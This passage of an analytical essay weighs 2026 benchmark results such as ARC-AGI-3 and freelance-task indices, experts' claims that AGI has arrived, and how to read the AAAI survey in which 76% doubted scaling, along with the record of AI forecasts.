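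These numbers count against the claim that GPT-6 Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A success rate of 21% is far below "most", and the index counts a tie with the professional as a success. OpenAI has its own test of work tasks from 44 occupations, called GDPval, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra. It did report results on other tests of office skills, including OSWorld 2.0, in which an agent operates a computer. OpenAI gives Astra's score there as 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

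### Games without instructions

Chollet would object that even a perfect score on paid work might reflect skills from the training data. ARC-AGI-3, the latest released benchmark in his series, tests whether a system can learn something new. The system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. It has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions it takes with the number that people needed on their first try.

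When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.51%. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. The table gives some later scores from Faisal and from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

| Model | Standard software | Software that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
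| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the standard software, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other software also keeps the hidden reasoning behind each move and shortens it when it gets too long. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argues that the higher score should be credited to this software, which engineers call a harness. The software does raise the score, but it contains no knowledge of the games. It lets the model remember what it was thinking, as a human player does. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard software, depending on how much reasoning it did. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. Its lower scores therefore seem to have been mainly the result of forgetting its earlier reasoning.

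Earlier in the summer, a scaffold had made an even bigger difference. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got models to play "like physicists". The model decides which coloured squares are objects, writes a program that predicts what each action will do, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program. GPT-5.6 Sol normally scored 13.33% on the public games, but it scored 95.35% with this scaffold and the same weights. The comparison slightly overstates the scaffold's effect, because the researchers replayed games with low scores at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

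That scaffold closely resembles Popper's conjecture and criticism. The language model supplied the guesses, so the scaffold's designers didn't need to explain where good guesses come from. They only needed a way to catch the bad ones. This works because every action in a game produces clear feedback.

Astra also does some of this without such a scaffold. ARC Prize found it invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "retract10 to2" for moving one part of a mechanism. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve mazes, then others for combat and predicting guards' movements. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure it learned the games more efficiently than people, the ability Chollet thought earlier models lacked.

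ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is a general AI. The games are small and always respond to an action in the same way, and each has a fixed goal for the player to discover. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was impressed that Astra builds explicit models of unfamiliar worlds. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and says nobody knows how robust the ability is. ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas.

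### Ten abilities and an average

*A Definition of AGI* scores AI systems on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. It takes these abilities from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The ten separate scores are more informative than their total, because the total can hide a serious weakness.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
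|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. A system with full marks for everything else would have a nearly human total of 90%, but it would be like a brilliant colleague who forgot every evening what she had learned that day. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 zero. That is too harsh, since GPT-5 was plainly useful, but multiplying makes more sense for jobs that require every ability.

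GPT-5's scores are out of date. The results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the best models of late 2026 would score higher on reasoning about new problems, and probably on working memory. They aren't much evidence about long-term memory, because a model that keeps its reasoning during a game won't necessarily remember the game next month. A scaffold can save notes for later, and for many jobs that may be enough. But notes work less well as a substitute for a skill that improves with practice, which is why Hassabis put continual learning on his list of missing abilities.

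The framework leaves out physical skills because it is meant to measure cognition, but tidying an unfamiliar kitchen also takes a good deal of thought. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, robots in a detailed simulation had to do 50 household jobs, and the winning entry earned only about 26% of the available credit. I wouldn't rely on that figure now, given that the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 99% in about six months. Robots may improve more slowly, though, because they have less data to learn from than language models do and can't undo some mistakes, such as breaking a plate.

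### Whether generality has arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. He particularly emphasized its ability to operate a computer. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him more bluntly: "I think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, agreed.

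In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales promised to eat his hat if nobody could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra fails at. He also pointed out that ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of intelligence. Someone will probably find a failure of the kind Walsh describes, but a single one would be weak evidence that Astra lacks general intelligence, because clever people make childish mistakes too. Failing at a whole type of task that children manage would be stronger evidence.

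In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already general, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas suggested language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it can go on to do almost anything else. People with brain damage may lose the ability to speak or understand words but still be able to play chess or compose music. By contrast, Agüera y Arcas says that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in a language model, and that the model can call on other programs where it is weak.

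He is right about how wide a range of requests these models will accept, but accepting a request doesn't mean they can do it well. In October 2025, agents could attempt every kind of project in the Remote Labor Index but did acceptable work on almost none of them. If general AI means having the breadth of human ability, and not just a willingness to try, then AI has gradually become more general but isn't fully general.

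Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint is odd, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be a general AI by most definitions. The lack of a creative spark is harder to judge from the mathematics, because the model that solved Navier–Stokes was more capable than Astra and OpenAI had not released it.

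Joscha Bach objects that current systems have to read too much, and that they use too much computing power even for simple questions. Astra usually needed fewer steps than people did on ARC-AGI-3, but only after training on vast amounts of text, so its efficiency only partly answers the first objection. LeCun rejects the label "general" altogether because he thinks even people are not general.

The best results of 2026 also came from different systems. An unreleased OpenAI model solved Navier–Stokes, Claude Fable 5.2 did best on freelance work, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed ARC-AGI-3. A general AI would need all these abilities in one system. That may not be a large obstacle, because all three are general models built with broadly similar methods. But Brockman was talking about one particular model, which failed about four out of five freelance projects according to Anthropic's figures.

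## Surveys of researchers and the record of forecasts

People who reject claims like Brockman's that AGI has arrived often cite a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran the survey for its March 2025 report, written by 24 experienced researchers.

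### What AAAI asked, and whom

AAAI (2025) opened the survey to its whole community, and 475 people responded. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. Roughly a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

According to the summary of the answers on AGI, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The summary quotes only fragments of the question.

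Respondents could choose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. A little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI systems with bodies. The share was 36% for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and the report warns that these people selected themselves. If the share for AGI fell in the same range, about 150 to 260 people answered those questions. The 76% would then represent about 110 to 200 people, rather than 361 out of 475.

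One researcher might have taken "current AI approaches" to mean training larger language models on more text, while another included reinforcement learning, tools and scaffolds. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts advances into routine engineering, "standard breakthroughs" such as OpenAI's first reasoning models of 2024, and "paradigm shifts" as big as the pretrained transformer. Someone who expected general AI to need two more standard breakthroughs could have answered "unlikely" because scaling alone wouldn't be enough, or "likely" because companies make such breakthroughs while they scale. The quoted wording also doesn't define AGI or set a deadline.

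Journalists then reported the result as more specific than it was. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* presented the question as one about adding computing power and data. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed it to language models. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* changed the result most, since a researcher can think a path is incomplete without thinking it is wrong.

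### Doubting a plan and denying that one exists

The survey asked researchers whether scaling would work. Scaling is itself a concrete proposal, and the 76% who doubted it may have preferred another, so the result doesn't mean they think nobody has one.

Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 30% chance of reaching general AI, so she ticks "unlikely". She also gives five other published plans a 10% chance each. If the plans succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

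1 − 0.7 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

She would be among the 76%, yet think somebody has probably already published a plan that works. Real plans share assumptions, so they would tend to fail together, and the true chance that at least one works would be lower. Still, nobody could infer her view of the other plans from her answer about scaling.

Other answers in the survey suggest that many respondents did have ideas about what was missing. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they work with explicit rules and facts, as Soar does. This is a view about which direction to take rather than a design. The estimate looks too high for mathematics, given the proofs of 2026, which neural networks mostly produced and symbolic checkers verified.

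*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls the choice between scaling and new approaches "arguably the central disagreement". The sceptics of scaling it describes vary widely. Some expect targeted improvements, such as LeCun's method for training world models, to be enough. Others think current systems can't invent the architectures that would reach AGI, because that takes conceptual leaps that only people can reliably make. This second view is the closest to Deutsch's, though people can hold it without believing that a theory of creativity has to come first. AAAI's figure doesn't show how many people hold the second view.

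In January 2025 Altman claimed that "we" know how to build AGI. If "we" includes AI researchers in general, the survey counts against that claim, because most of the researchers who answered didn't expect the leading plan to succeed.

### Surveys about routes, speed and policy

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes an older survey that asked more directly which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. The survey went to invited experts in 2012 and 2013, around the time of Deutsch's first essay, and they could choose several approaches. About 48% chose cognitive science, 40% neural networks, 36% large datasets, and 33% methods that were still completely unknown. Cognitive science thus had more support than neural networks or large datasets, which have since produced most of the progress.

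Surveys from late 2025 and 2026 mostly concern speed, policy or politics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes monthly surveys that compare computer scientists, economists and other experts with the general public and with superforecasters, people who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives results from spring 2026. One question was when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

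The results of another LEAP question are easy to misread. The institute described several scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually say that each one matched reality best. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the "rapid" scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a plain probability and corrected it after readers objected. An expected share can be very different from a probability. Someone who is sure that progress will be slow would still answer 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

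In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported that foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything except that governments were failing to keep up. That November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. Some of them presumably expect present methods to lead to something very powerful, but a person could also want a slowdown because of harm that existing systems already do.

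| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI, published March 2025 | Some of 475 people, mostly academics | Whether scaling current approaches will yield AGI |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Experts, superforecasters and the public | When AI will manage eight-hour software tasks |
| Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026 | 350 foreign policy experts | Who will have and govern frontier AI by 2035 |
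| Survey reported by Sandle, November 2026 | AI researchers | Whether to slow or stop frontier development |

The later questions in the table can't update AAAI's 76% because they are about different things. A survey would be more useful if it specified which methods count as current and asked respondents how many advances of each size in AI Frontiers' scheme are still to come.

### How much the sample and the wording matter

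Two small surveys show how much the results depend on who answers. James Barrat and Ben Goertzel polled participants after a 2011 conference on AGI. More than 200 people had registered for the conference and 60 replied to the poll, nearly half of whom expected AGI before 2030, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*. In 2016 Oren Etzioni surveyed 193 Fellows of AAAI, senior researchers whom the society had honoured. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that more than 90% of the 80 who replied thought superintelligence was over 25 years away or would never come. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, which explains some of the gap, but people who attend a conference on AGI are also more likely than most to think it is coming.

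Wording can change forecasts a lot, even within one survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how people think about tasks and jobs. The forecast for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

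### How the forecasts turned out

In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, most respondents wanted the field to keep a public record of predictions about AI and check them regularly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, made a similar check of predictions for the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress, and AI experts had come closer but still expected too little. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

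| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
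| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a problem like a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd blames his errors partly on not knowing whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He also misjudged how scores grow. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores can climb surprisingly fast.

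Some forecasts were close to the actual results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. That forecast was higher than the score Todd later predicted for the end of 2026. But forecasters underestimated scores on a test of computer use by about 13 percentage points and on a test of hacking skill by 20.

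Some forecasters expected faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the scenario's co-authors Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far.

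### Speed and missing ideas

A person can badly underestimate next year's benchmark scores or revenue and still be right that general AI needs a new idea. Customers will pay a lot for a system that can't learn a trade, and a system can score 94% on a benchmark while lacking an ability that the benchmark doesn't test.

The essay *Continual Learning* argues that researchers can extrapolate from past progress in reasoning or vision, but not in long-term learning, where GPT-5 scored zero on *A Definition of AGI*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls forecasts beyond a change of paradigm "quite vacuous", because nobody knows how much computing power or what data the new methods would need. If an idea is missing, a good record of forecasting existing trends doesn't help much in predicting when somebody will have it. Company leaders' short-term accuracy is therefore only weak support for their claims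 about AGI, especially since they see their own models months before anyone else does.

The mathematics forecast differs from the others because many people thought AI would need more than a continuation of the trend to solve a famous open problem. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. He had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need "genuinely novel insights". In December 2024, the median researcher expected a solution to take nearly 30 years, but it took 21 months. This forecast comes closest to a scored prediction about whether AI is missing a necessary idea, and the people who expected the gap to hold AI back were wrong.

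That should make us somewhat less trusting of researchers' sense of what present methods can't do. It doesn't show that the AAAI respondents were wrong, because they were asked about general AI, and mathematics has proof checkers that most other work lacks. They were also a different group from the people who made the forecast about mathematics.

### Who benefits from each answer

Company leaders have a reason to predict rapid progress, because they need investors to pay for it. Some sceptics have money at stake too, including LeCun and Sutskever, who run companies whose appeal to investors depends partly on the belief that scaling language models won't be enough to build general AI.

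Academics have careers to protect, and most can't afford to train the largest models. Some have spent decades on methods that scaling has displaced. The AAAI panel included Brooks, who chaired the chapter on hype, and Laird, who contributed to the one on cognitive science. In the hype chapter, 79% of those who answered disagreed that the current perception of AI matched reality, and 74% thought hype was driving the direction of research. They may well be right about research priorities. But the 79% could include some who thought the public was underestimating AI, because the statement about perception didn't specify the direction of the error.

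Forecasters have commitments as well. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype, so the results help his case. He chose which forecasts to examine, though he also published his own worst forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who are committed to the view that AI is a "normal" technology, warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

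Opinions deserve more weight when they go against the holder's interests. The AAAI panel, as The Decoder reports, found that AI systems were poor at long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked human-like memory for events. Hassabis, whose company sells large models, has named much the same gaps. This agreement between academics who distrust the hype and the head of a leading laboratory is better evidence than the 76%. But it is evidence only that particular abilities were missing, and neither the panel nor Hassabis has shown that supplying them requires a theory of creativity.
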